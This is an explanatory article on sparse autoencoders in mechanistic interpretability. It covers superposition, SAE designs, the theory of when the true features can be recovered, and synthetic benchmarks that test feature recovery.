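# When sparse feature methods recover a language model's real computations and when they fail

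## What do sparse feature methods do, and what can be claimed for them?

Sparse feature methods are used to study the inside of a neural network, nearly always a large language model. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers, and these methods rewrite each list as a sum of a few parts from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each part stands for one concept the model uses, such as French text, praise or an open bracket. The best-known method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain how a model arrives at its output.

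It is hard to tell whether the hope comes true, partly because researchers mean several things when they say a method has found a feature.

### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process every token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds one list of numbers per token, called an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses Pythia-70M for part of its work, a small open model whose activations have 512 entries.

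A layer has two main components. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position separately. Neither component overwrites the activation. Each one reads it and adds something to it, so that a running total, the residual stream, passes up through the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer $\ell$ as

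$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the total once attention has made its addition. Inside the MLP, a matrix first expands the activation into a longer list. A simple nonlinear function then acts on every entry of that list by itself, and a second matrix shrinks the result back to the original length. In the original transformer the function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The entries of the longer list are the neurons.

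Neurons were an obvious place to look for concepts, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a set of axes singled out in this way a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate all its axes, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and get a model that behaves identically, so there is no reason to expect any single entry of its activation vector to mean anything in particular.

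### Why researchers looked past single neurons

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and an observer can learn very little from the fact that one is active.

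Two hypotheses offer a way round the problem. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and this direction need not line up with any neuron. An activation is then approximately a weighted sum,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

in which $\phi_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the strength of that feature on the current input. A feature here is a property of the input that the model itself represents. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors with which models represent single words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen". Probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on activations to detect a chosen concept, work for many concepts. So does steering, in which one adds a direction to the activation and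 watches the output change. Barez and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all concepts are best represented by directions, from a weak one that covers only some. They judge it a useful approximation rather than a law, since researchers have found representations that a single direction describes badly.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a model also stores more features than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has many more that are nearly perpendicular. If a model uses these for its features, the features overlap slightly, and one active feature looks like faint activity in others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then rarely occur together.

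*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can be useful even in a single dimension. Suppose one number has to store two independent yes-or-no features, and the network writes the first as $+1$ and the second as $-1$. A reader that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are present, because they sum to zero and both seem absent. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, this happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the reader accounts for about 99% of the variation in each feature. The nonlinear step is essential because a purely linear reader never accounts for more than half of the variation, however rare the features become.

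Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this kind of arrangement. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, a network represented only the two most important ones, giving each its own dimension. When the features were sparse, it stored additional ones in directions that were not perpendicular. These toy networks were known to use superposition, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

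Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and researchers still dispute whether it explains what neurons do. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that if a network stores two features at right angles and then rotates both by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features even though they are still at right angles to each other.

### The sparse autoencoder

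If activations really are sums of a few directions out of many, one can try to work backwards from a large collection of activations to the directions. An SAE is a small separate network that attempts this. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a longer list $z$, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximate activation $\hat h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = D z + b_d.$$

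Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent, and the matching column of $D$ is that latent's direction. The columns together form the dictionary, which usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Many papers call the latents "features" as well, a habit that takes for granted the very thing one would like to find out. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

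The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on latent activity, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between them. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without the penalty, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating it into features. Designers also commonly fix the length of each column of $D$ at one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by halving every latent value and doubling the length of every column, without reducing the number of active latents.

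Researchers usually report two metrics. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, and explained variance is the fraction of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction captures, where 1 is perfect. The training loss has no term for what a latent means or for how later layers use the activation. A person or another language model labels the latents after training by looking at the texts that activate them.

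A very small case shows the arithmetic. Take activations with two entries and a dictionary of three latents, labelled "praise", "French" and "code", whose directions lie 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

Let the encoder use the same three directions, with no biases. It takes the dot product of the activation $(2, 0)$ with each direction and gets the scores $2$, $-1$ and $-1$. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, which gives $z = (2, 0, 0)$. The decoder then computes $2 \times (1, 0) = (2, 0)$, which reconstructs the activation perfectly from one active latent.

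With $\lambda = 0.4$, the loss is $0 + 0.4 \times 2 = 0.80$. If the encoder output 1.8 instead of 2, the squared error would be $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and the penalty $0.72$, so the total would fall to $0.76$. Training therefore favours values that are too low. This problem is called shrinkage, and several later designs were developed to remove it.

Suppose a text contains praise at strength 2 and French at strength 1. Its activation is $2d_1 + d_2 = (1.5,\,0.87)$. The encoder's scores are $1.5$, $0$ and $-1.5$, so $z = (1.5, 0, 0)$ and the reconstruction is $(1.5, 0)$. This code misses French entirely and understates praise. The correct code, $(2, 1, 0)$, would reconstruct the activation exactly and have a lower loss, 1.20 instead of 1.35. The encoder does not find it because one matrix multiplication and a ReLU cannot undo the overlap between the directions.

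Slower algorithms that search for the best code for each activation could do better than an SAE's encoder. Bricken and colleagues tried several but chose the weaker SAE encoder for two reasons. An SAE can learn from billions of activations, and a strong search procedure might extract features that the model itself cannot access. The SAE's encoder resembles the model's own MLP layers, so it should be about as good as they are at separating features.

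Most of the later variants change how the code becomes sparse. The original L1 design uses the penalty above, which pushes weak latents to zero and shrinks the rest. A TopK SAE, the design in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $k$ highest scores on each token and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ scores per token across a whole batch, so a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and leaves any score above it unchanged. Matryoshka SAEs, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), instead change the structure of the dictionary. They train nested dictionaries of increasing size at the same time, and each must reconstruct the activation using only its own latents.

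A transcoder is a sparse network, similar in form to an SAE, that predicts the output of a model component, usually an MLP, from its input. It therefore imitates a computation, whereas an SAE describes a state, and this makes transcoders natural building blocks for circuits.

### From toy networks to commercial models

Neuroscientists in the 1990s used sparse dictionary learning to break natural images down into sparse sums of learned parts, and compared the parts with the responses of cells in the visual cortex. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied the technique to all the residual-stream layers of a language model at once. In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues connected it to superposition, listing it as one of three possible ways to find the hidden features.

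In autumn 2023 two groups reported that SAEs worked on small but real language models. Cunningham and colleagues trained them on two Pythia models. They scored a latent by having a language model describe it from sample texts and then use the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts. Their latents scored better on average than single neurons, random directions and the output of older statistical methods. The advantage was large in early layers and had almost vanished by the last one. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on them. They examined one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail and argued that its typical latent was interpretable. They said they were agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are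 only a convenient description after the fact.

Researchers soon scaled the method to large models. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported interpretable latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. OpenAI's TopK work the following month included SAEs for GPT-4. Shu and colleagues cite a latent for "sycophantic praise" from the Anthropic work and one for the idea that humans have flaws from the OpenAI work. These results showed that the method runs on large models and yields latents that people can label, but they did not settle what can be concluded from such a label.

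### Four different claims

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that disagreements about SAEs often come from comparing answers to different questions. They distinguish four outcomes:

- Recoverability: the method finds the structure it was meant to find, in cases where someone has specified that structure.
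- Semantic interpretability: a description of the latent predicts when it is active, or what it does, well enough to rule out rival descriptions.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: the explanation identifies computations that the original model uses.
- Behavioural utility: the latent helps with a stated task, such as classifying texts or changing what the model writes.

A latent labelled "positive sentiment" may predict the sentiment of a review, it may make the model's text more positive when adjusted, and it may carry the model's own estimate of the review's sentiment. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that these claims need separate tests. A small calculation in their survey, based on a 2024 argument by Makelov and colleagues, shows how adjusting a latent can make the text more positive even if the latent doesn't carry the model's estimate.

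Suppose a model's activations consist of three numbers, and it computes its verdict on a review's sentiment by adding the second and the third. A positive review produces $(2, 0, 1)$, with a verdict of 1, and a neutral one produces $(0, 0, 0)$, with a verdict of 0. The first number tracks sentiment, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second could change the verdict, but it is zero on both reviews, so the third accounts for the whole difference in verdicts. Suppose we then copy the positive review's component along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ into the neutral review. The difference between the two activations has a component of $\sqrt 2$ along $v$, so the neutral activation becomes $(1, 1, 0)$ and its verdict rises from 0 to 1.

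Judged by its results, $v$ is a sentiment direction, because it separates the two reviews and editing along it turns one verdict into the other. But the edit takes its information from a number the model doesn't use and acts through a number that is normally zero, while the third number doesn't change. The edit is therefore useful, but it doesn't work through the model's usual mechanism. Nobody has shown that trained SAEs commonly fail in this way, and Lamsiyah and colleagues do not claim that they do, but the example shows that an edit's success is not enough to establish how the model does the task.

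A latent can also play a real part in the model's computation without being useful for controlling its output. Suppose the model's verdict runs through the sentiment latent's direction, but a second route carries the same information. Ablating the latent, which means removing it and rerunning the model, then leaves the output unchanged. Usefulness also depends on the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one system that removes language identity from text representations so that a search can match documents across languages, and a benchmark that tests how well methods strengthen that property to control which language a model writes in.

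An accurate label doesn't show that the model uses a latent or has a matching feature. A latent labeled "positive sentiment" might be active on praise in reviews that no one used when writing the label, and inactive on sarcastic complaints full of positive words. Those results would support the label. But the latent may still be like the first number in the example, which carries information that is never used. Or the model may have separate features for praise of food, of films and of people, in which case a latent that covers all three matches none of them.

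In synthetic experiments, the features an SAE recovers normally have no meaning. A researcher draws some random directions, names one of them "sentiment", and mixes them into artificial activations. An SAE that finds this direction has fully recovered it, although no text expressed any sentiment and no model computed anything with it. A feature recovered from a real model might also have no natural human description. Barez and colleagues allow for such concepts, which a network reuses consistently.

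Shi and colleagues use a finer division, with six levels of claim. The lowest three concern whether a feature is there: some decoder estimates it better with the activation than without, a decoder of a stated kind reads it accurately, and a method identifies its actual direction. The upper three are that the model still behaves normally when a reconstruction replaces the activation, that editing the feature changes behaviour through the proposed pathway, and that the account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. None of the levels covers whether a person can understand the feature. The word "recovered" tends to hide the distinction between the second and third levels, since one can read a feature's value accurately without knowing the direction in which the model stores it.

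Recoverability is the hardest of the four claims to test on a real model, because the test needs a list of the model's features to compare against, and there is no agreed list. There isn't even a settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and wrote with one in mind, which ties features to the neurons of sufficiently large models, but they warned against committing to any definition too early.

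## What must be true for the real features to be recoverable?

Even without an agreed list of a model's features, we can ask whether activations that are sparse sums of feature directions determine those directions, or whether other dictionaries would account for the activations just as well. Mathematicians studied this problem in compressed sensing and dictionary learning long before language models, and several recent papers adapt their answers to SAEs.

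### Many dictionaries for the same activations

Without sparsity, the activations determine very little. Take a dictionary $D$ and codes $z$ with $h = Dz$, and choose any invertible matrix $R$. Then

$$h = Dz = (DR)(R^{-1}z),$$

so $DR$ is a different dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly. As Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, stress, one needs some further principle for preferring one solution to the others.

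Even when the dictionary is known, an activation may not determine its code. If the dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions, some combination of the directions sums to zero, and adding that combination's coefficients to a code leaves the activation unchanged. In the earlier example, the praise, French and code directions are 120 degrees apart and sum to zero, so the codes $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(3, 2, 1)$ give the same activation.

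Sparsity can rule out the surplus codes, depending on a property of the dictionary called its spark. This is the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with no weight equal to zero, comes to zero. If at most $m$ features are active on any input, then the condition

$$\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2m$$

makes every code unique. To see why, suppose two different codes gave the same activation. Their difference would have at most $2m$ nonzero entries, and $D$ would send it to zero. Some $2m$ or fewer directions would then be linearly dependent, which contradicts the condition.

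For example, the directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.71, 0.71)$ have a spark of 3, because any two are independent but all three are not. If only one feature is ever active, the condition holds, since 3 is greater than 2. Each nonzero activation then lies along one of the three directions, which identifies the active feature. If two features can be active, the spark would have to exceed 4. It doesn't, and different codes can produce the same activation. The activation $(2, 1)$ is both $2d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 + 1.41\,d_3$. An SAE's sparsity penalty favours the second code, whose strengths add up to 2.41 instead of 3, even if the model used the first.

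The spark condition is stricter than necessary when strengths cannot be negative. The three directions 120 degrees apart also have a spark of 3, but they divide the plane into three sectors, and the only pair of features that can produce an activation inside a sector is the pair whose directions border it. Codes with two active features are therefore unique. Uniqueness fails with three active features because, as Shi and colleagues point out, equal amounts of all three give the same activation as none at all, so no decoder could distinguish these inputs.

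Computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, describe two common substitutes:

- Mutual coherence is the largest overlap between any two directions, measured by the absolute value of their cosine. If it is low enough for the number of active features, codes are unique. It is easy to compute but pessimistic. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, according to Shi and colleagues, it can certify only about as many active features as the square root of the number of dimensions.
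- The restricted isometry property requires $D$ to roughly preserve the length of every sparse code, so that $(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$ for some $\delta$ below 1. If this holds for codes with up to $2m$ active features, the difference between two codes can never vanish.

Random directions have the restricted isometry property with high probability, even in fairly few dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million features with 100 active at once. A nonlinear search can recover the code from about 920 dimensions, while a purely linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical transformer has 4,096. These figures ignore constant factors, so they only indicate the scale. Also, the directions of a trained model's features may not resemble random ones.

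### When the dictionary is unknown

An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well as the codes, which requires sufficiently varied data. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, gave conditions under which both are unique, apart from the order and scale of the directions. Under those conditions, any sparse learning algorithm that reconstructs the data also recovers the original dictionary. But results of this type compare only dictionaries with the correct size and sparsity, and nobody knows either number for a language model.

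Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, allow both numbers to vary. They postulate that there are $N$ features such that every activation is exactly a non-negative sum of at most $m$ of their directions, and that the directions satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property. They call these features atomic.

They also need a richness condition. For every set of $m$ features, the strengths that occur must not all fit inside finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. Roughly, every combination of $m$ features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. This is an idealisation, because a finite collection of texts gives finitely many codes, which always fit inside finitely many lines.

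Theorem 1 concerns any rival dictionary that also rebuilds every activation exactly. The rival must be identical to the atomic one, apart from the order of its directions, if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it has the same number of directions and the same limit on active ones;
- it never uses as many as $m$ directions at once;
- it has fewer than $N$ directions and always uses fewer than $2m$ at once.

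So a smaller dictionary that is still exact must use at least twice as many directions on some input. To prove this, Peng and colleagues link each atomic direction to the directions needed to rebuild it in a rival dictionary. If the rival dictionary always uses fewer than $2m$ directions, each atomic direction can be matched to a different rival direction, so the rival dictionary cannot be smaller. The theorem does not cover larger dictionaries that use $m$ or more directions at once. This matters in practice because one can't tell whether an SAE is too large without knowing $N$.

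Peng and colleagues explain the idea with a person who has to describe the view from a window in very few words. If there is a tree by a sidewalk every day, the person might invent the word "sidewalktree", which shortens both the vocabulary and each description by one word. But if a tree later appears without a sidewalk, the person has to call it a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The vocabulary is then as large as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and the description of a lone tree is longer. Separate words are therefore more efficient once trees and sidewalks sometimes appear apart.

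If two features never appear apart, no amount of data can separate them. If their strengths also stay in proportion, their joint contribution is always a multiple of one fixed direction, and the data cannot determine how to divide it. If their strengths vary independently, the data determine the plane that contains both directions, but not the directions themselves. For example, if "tree" is $(1, 0)$ and "sidewalk" is $(0, 1)$, two latents with directions proportional to $(1, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$ can rebuild every mixture, and both are active with positive strengths, just as the true pair would be. An example with a tree and no sidewalk would distinguish the two pairs, because the true pair needs only one latent to describe it and the false pair needs two.

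Theorem 2 is about dictionaries with $n$ latents, fewer than the true number of features, which is probably the usual case. Peng and colleagues assume that each feature sometimes appears without each other one, that the limit on active latents is exactly right, and that training gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(n)$ be the sum of these shares over all features except the $n$ most common. The dictionary then recovers every feature with

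$$p_i \ge C\,T(n),$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $n$ or $N$. Recovery here covers both the direction and the inputs on which the feature is active. Small dictionaries should therefore contain the most common features, and larger ones should keep those and add rarer ones. The proof first shows that some group of latents spans nearly the same space as each common group of features. Intersecting the groups then isolates single features: the plane of "tree" and "sidewalk" and the plane of "tree" and "car" share only the "tree" direction.

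The guarantee is weak. If a feature's share falls with the square of its rank, the guarantee covers only on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ features for a dictionary of $n$ latents, or about 100 when $n$ is 10,000. If shares fall in inverse proportion to rank, as word frequencies roughly do, the many rare features together outweigh even the most common one, and the theorem may guarantee nothing until the dictionary is close to full size. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger proportion of features in simulations, so the bound is probably far from the best possible.

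Hierarchies violate the assumption that each feature sometimes appears without each other one, since "dog" never appears without "pet". Theorem 3 covers families of one parent and two children, with exactly one child active whenever the parent is. A large enough dictionary still has latents that are active on the right inputs for the parent and both children, starting with the most common families. Their directions, however, need not be right. If $a_1$ is the parent's direction and $a_2$ a child's, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

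$$z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 = (z_1 + \lambda z_2)\,a_1 + z_2\,(a_2 - \lambda a_1).$$

Both sides have the same latents active on the same inputs, but on the right the direction for "dog" has some "pet" subtracted from it. A latent could then detect dogs perfectly even though its direction is the wrong one to add or remove when editing the model. Peng and colleagues derived predictions from the three theorems and found that these predictions held for SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

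### Very sparse data, and data that are not sparse

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies the SAE itself instead of comparing all possible dictionaries. Its SAE has no biases and uses the same matrix in its encoder and decoder. The paper assumes that features are active independently of one another and that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. As the probability that a feature is absent approaches 1, the true features become an optimal solution. If the number of latents also equals the number of features, that solution is unique. This result holds because features this rare almost never occur together in an input, so the SAE does not have to separate them.

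Away from this limit, Cui and colleagues show that features can shrink or vanish. In one example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. These two nearly cancel, so the SAE outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the weakest feature looks like the strongest. In another example, three features 120 degrees apart have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE outputs 0.3, 0 and 0. In the first example, strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 in opposite directions give exactly the same activation as 0.2 and 0, so the cancellation is not due to the SAE alone.

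The ban on positive overlaps also severely limits the number of features. A space of $d$ dimensions can contain at most $2d$ directions with no positive overlaps, so a 512-dimensional activation could hold at most 1,024 such features. Researchers suspect that language models use superposition to represent far more features than that.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) studies which latents can appear in an optimal dictionary, without assuming anything about how the data arose. The dictionary is optimized for the standard loss of squared error plus a penalty on total activity. The codes can take whatever values are best for each activation, so the analysis doesn't depend on an encoder.

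For two latents whose directions form an angle $\theta$, the condition is that $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and largest values that

$$\frac{\bar z_2}{\lvert \min \bar z_2 \rvert}$$

takes while latent 1 is off, where $\bar z_2$ is the activity of latent 2 minus its average. Independent sparse features pass easily, because each covers its whole range while the other is off. Now let latent 1 be "dog" and latent 2 "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the ratio is always $-1$. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which would make the two directions identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both latents, even if the model represents both concepts. It can instead have one latent for each breed, which is known as feature splitting, or a "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent that stays silent on labradors, which is absorption.

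This result differs from Theorem 3, where parents and children both survive, because the two use different measures of sparsity. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents, so a second latent adds no penalty while the limit allows it. Dorrell's loss penalizes total activity. If "dog" and the extra component for "labrador" are perpendicular and each has strength 1, two separate latents have a total activity of 2, while a single latent pointing between them has an activity of 1.41. So whether a hierarchy survives can depend on the loss as well as on the model.

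Dorrell derives two more similar effects. If a quantity varies along a single line and is away from its minimum on more than half of the inputs, the best dictionary splits it into two latents with opposite directions. This matches pairs of very active latents that other researchers found in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. In an extremely wide dictionary, the loss is lower when each data point that has its own direction from the centre of the data gets a separate latent. Such a dictionary has memorised the data, so widening a dictionary indefinitely under this loss does not lead to the true features.

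Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. He found no violations among 3,700 latents (about 14 million pairs) on the kind of text used to train the SAE, but he did find violations on French and German Wikipedia, on code, and on activations from other layers. An SAE that passes the test has latents compatible with an optimum for its training data, but that optimum may not match the model's features.

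### Why training can miss a unique answer

Even when only one sparse code fits an activation, an SAE's encoder may not find it. Researchers call this shortfall the amortisation gap, because the encoder applies one learned function to every input instead of searching for the best code each time. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), closing the gap requires an encoder expressive enough to return the best code and training good enough to find such an encoder.

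O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the usual encoder, which applies one matrix and then a simple nonlinear function, is not expressive enough to recover every sparse code. With $N$ features in $d$ dimensions, the matrix produces $N$ scores that can vary in only $d$ independent ways. The true codes occupy many different low-dimensional subspaces, and a function that acts on each score separately can't recover all of them. The proof applies whenever two or more features can be active at once, even if a slower search would recover every code. An encoder might still do well on the codes that are common in practice.

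Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use an encoder that works in several rounds. In each round it computes

$$z^{(t)} = \sigma\big(S z^{(t-1)} + W(h - b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ keeps only the largest entries, and the learned matrix $S$ can correct for overlaps with latents that are already active. The praise and French example shows how this helps. The correct code was $(2, 1, 0)$, but a single round gave $(1.5, 0, 0)$. Let $\sigma$ be ReLU, and let $S$ add half of each latent's value to the scores of the other two, which cancels the overlap between directions 120 degrees apart. The second round gives $(1.5, 0.75, 0)$ and the fifth gives $(1.97, 0.94, 0)$.

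Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if separate training runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes. This agreement is a minimum requirement because at least one of two disagreeing runs must be wrong, but it does not prove that either run found the true features. They prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, since for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents. They also prove that both dictionary and codes are nearly unique if reconstruction error is low, no two latents always occur together, activation strengths vary enough, and a weaker form of restricted isometry holds. This weaker form covers only combinations of latents that actually occur, so researchers can measure it.

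Their full design combines the repeated encoder with two other changes. It allows negative strengths, so that one latent can replace a pair of opposite ones, and it penalises overlap between latents that are likely to be active together. On artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the sets of active latents in two runs overlapped by 0.997, where 1 is complete agreement, compared with 0.113 for a TopK SAE. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, the full design had the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs they tried, but the overlap was only 0.375, slightly below the TopK SAE's 0.398. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. Another possibility is that the model's activations do not fit the sparse description that the artificial data was built to fit.

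A better encoder also can't make up for a wrong dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the encoder and the dictionary separately, using artificial data with 50 to 10,000 features. When they searched for the best code with the true dictionary, the recovered feature strengths correlated with the true ones at 0.95 or above at every size. The same search with a trained SAE's dictionary did little better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong. An older method that alternates between finding codes and updating the dictionary did well with few features, but its correlation fell to about 0.3 at 10,000, so neither method learned an accurate enough dictionary at that size.

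### Which assumptions hold in language models?

The theorems use different combinations of the assumptions below, so the failure of one assumption does not invalidate every theorem. Some researchers try to make an assumption true by changing the model. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language model together with an SAE while forcing the dictionary's directions to be nearly perpendicular. Any features recovered this way belong to the altered model.

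| Assumption | Status in language models |
|---|---|
| Activations are sums of fixed feature directions | Holds approximately for many concepts and fails for some, including features that follow curves |
| Only a few features are active at once, and the limit is known | Untested for the model's own features; the right limit is unknown, and some SAE latents are active on 10 to 50% of tokens |
| Feature directions overlap little | Probably fails in its strict form: Barez and colleagues consider high coherence likely unavoidable. Weaker forms are untested, because researchers can measure only learned directions |
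| All combinations of features occur, with freely varying strengths | Fails in its exact form for any finite set of texts; whether real text comes close enough is untested |
| Each feature sometimes occurs without each other one | Fails wherever a model represents both a general concept and a special case of it |
| Features are so rare that two almost never occur together, and no directions overlap positively | Very unlikely, since SAEs typically need dozens of latents per token; the ban on positive overlaps fails if features outnumber dimensions by more than two to one |
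| The dictionary reconstructs activations almost perfectly | Fails for current SAEs, which leave part of the activation unexplained |
| The encoder can find the best code for every activation | Fails in general for the usual one-step encoder, by the proof of O'Neill and colleagues; the size of the gap on real features is unknown |
| Training finds the best dictionary | Fails in large artificial tests; impossible to check directly in a language model, though runs often disagree |

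## Do sparse autoencoders find the right features when the answer is known?

The most direct way to test whether an SAE recovers the right features is to train it on artificial activations, which researchers build from features they choose. The SAE trains without access to the true feature directions, and researchers then compare those directions with the ones in its dictionary.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

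In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. Each artificial activation is a sum of about 20 of these features, which are active independently and with strengths that vary around 1. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on this data with the correct settings (3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20). For each true feature, they took the highest cosine between its direction and that of any latent, and looked for values above 0.8.

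In the easier version of the test, where all features are equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200. Yet these three designs reached an explained variance of about 0.67, which most researchers would consider reasonably good.

In the more realistic version, the most common features appear on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Matryoshka found a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common.

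In these percentages, a rare feature counts as much as a common one. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. So if TopK found the most common features, it missed very few of the feature occurrences in a typical input. But a researcher looking for a rare feature, such as one for a dangerous behaviour that seldom occurs, would probably not find it.

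The wrong dictionaries reconstruct well because, with 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, some set of 20 will usually add up to something near the activation, whatever the latents' directions are. The test is also close to the limit of what any method could decode. Decoding $m$ active features out of $N$ takes an estimated $m \ln(N/m)$ dimensions, the formula behind the figure of 920 in the previous section, and here that is $20 \ln 160 \approx 101$. TopK's near-perfect score shows that the equal-frequency data do determine the directions, so the failure of the other three must come from their designs or their training.

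Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it allows exactly 20 latents on every input, which leaves less room for training to find other solutions. They don't recommend TopK for language models on this basis. On activations from Gemma 2, TopK SAEs did only slightly better than versions with randomly frozen parts, and they concluded that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simple setup.

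### Adding hierarchy and correlation

Real concepts depend on one another, and *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) includes some of this structure in a larger artificial data set. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child can be active only when its parent is, as with "golden retriever" and "dog". Two children of the same parent are never active together, and a child is more strongly active when its parent is. Features across the whole set also have weak random correlations. The most common feature is active on 40% of inputs and the rarest on 0.05%.

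The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that any SAE for a language model has fewer latents than the model has features. They measure recovery with two scores, for which 1 is perfect. The direction score pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that match best overall, and averages their absolute cosine similarities. The detection score, F1, measures how well each latent detects the feature that its direction matches best. It combines precision, the share of the latent's activity that coincides with the feature, and recall, the share of the feature's occurrences in which the latent is active.

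The results below come from the website for Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* benchmark. All the SAEs have an L0 of 25, which is about how many of the 4,096 most common features are active per input.

| SAE type | Detection (F1) | Direction match | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Original L1 design | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
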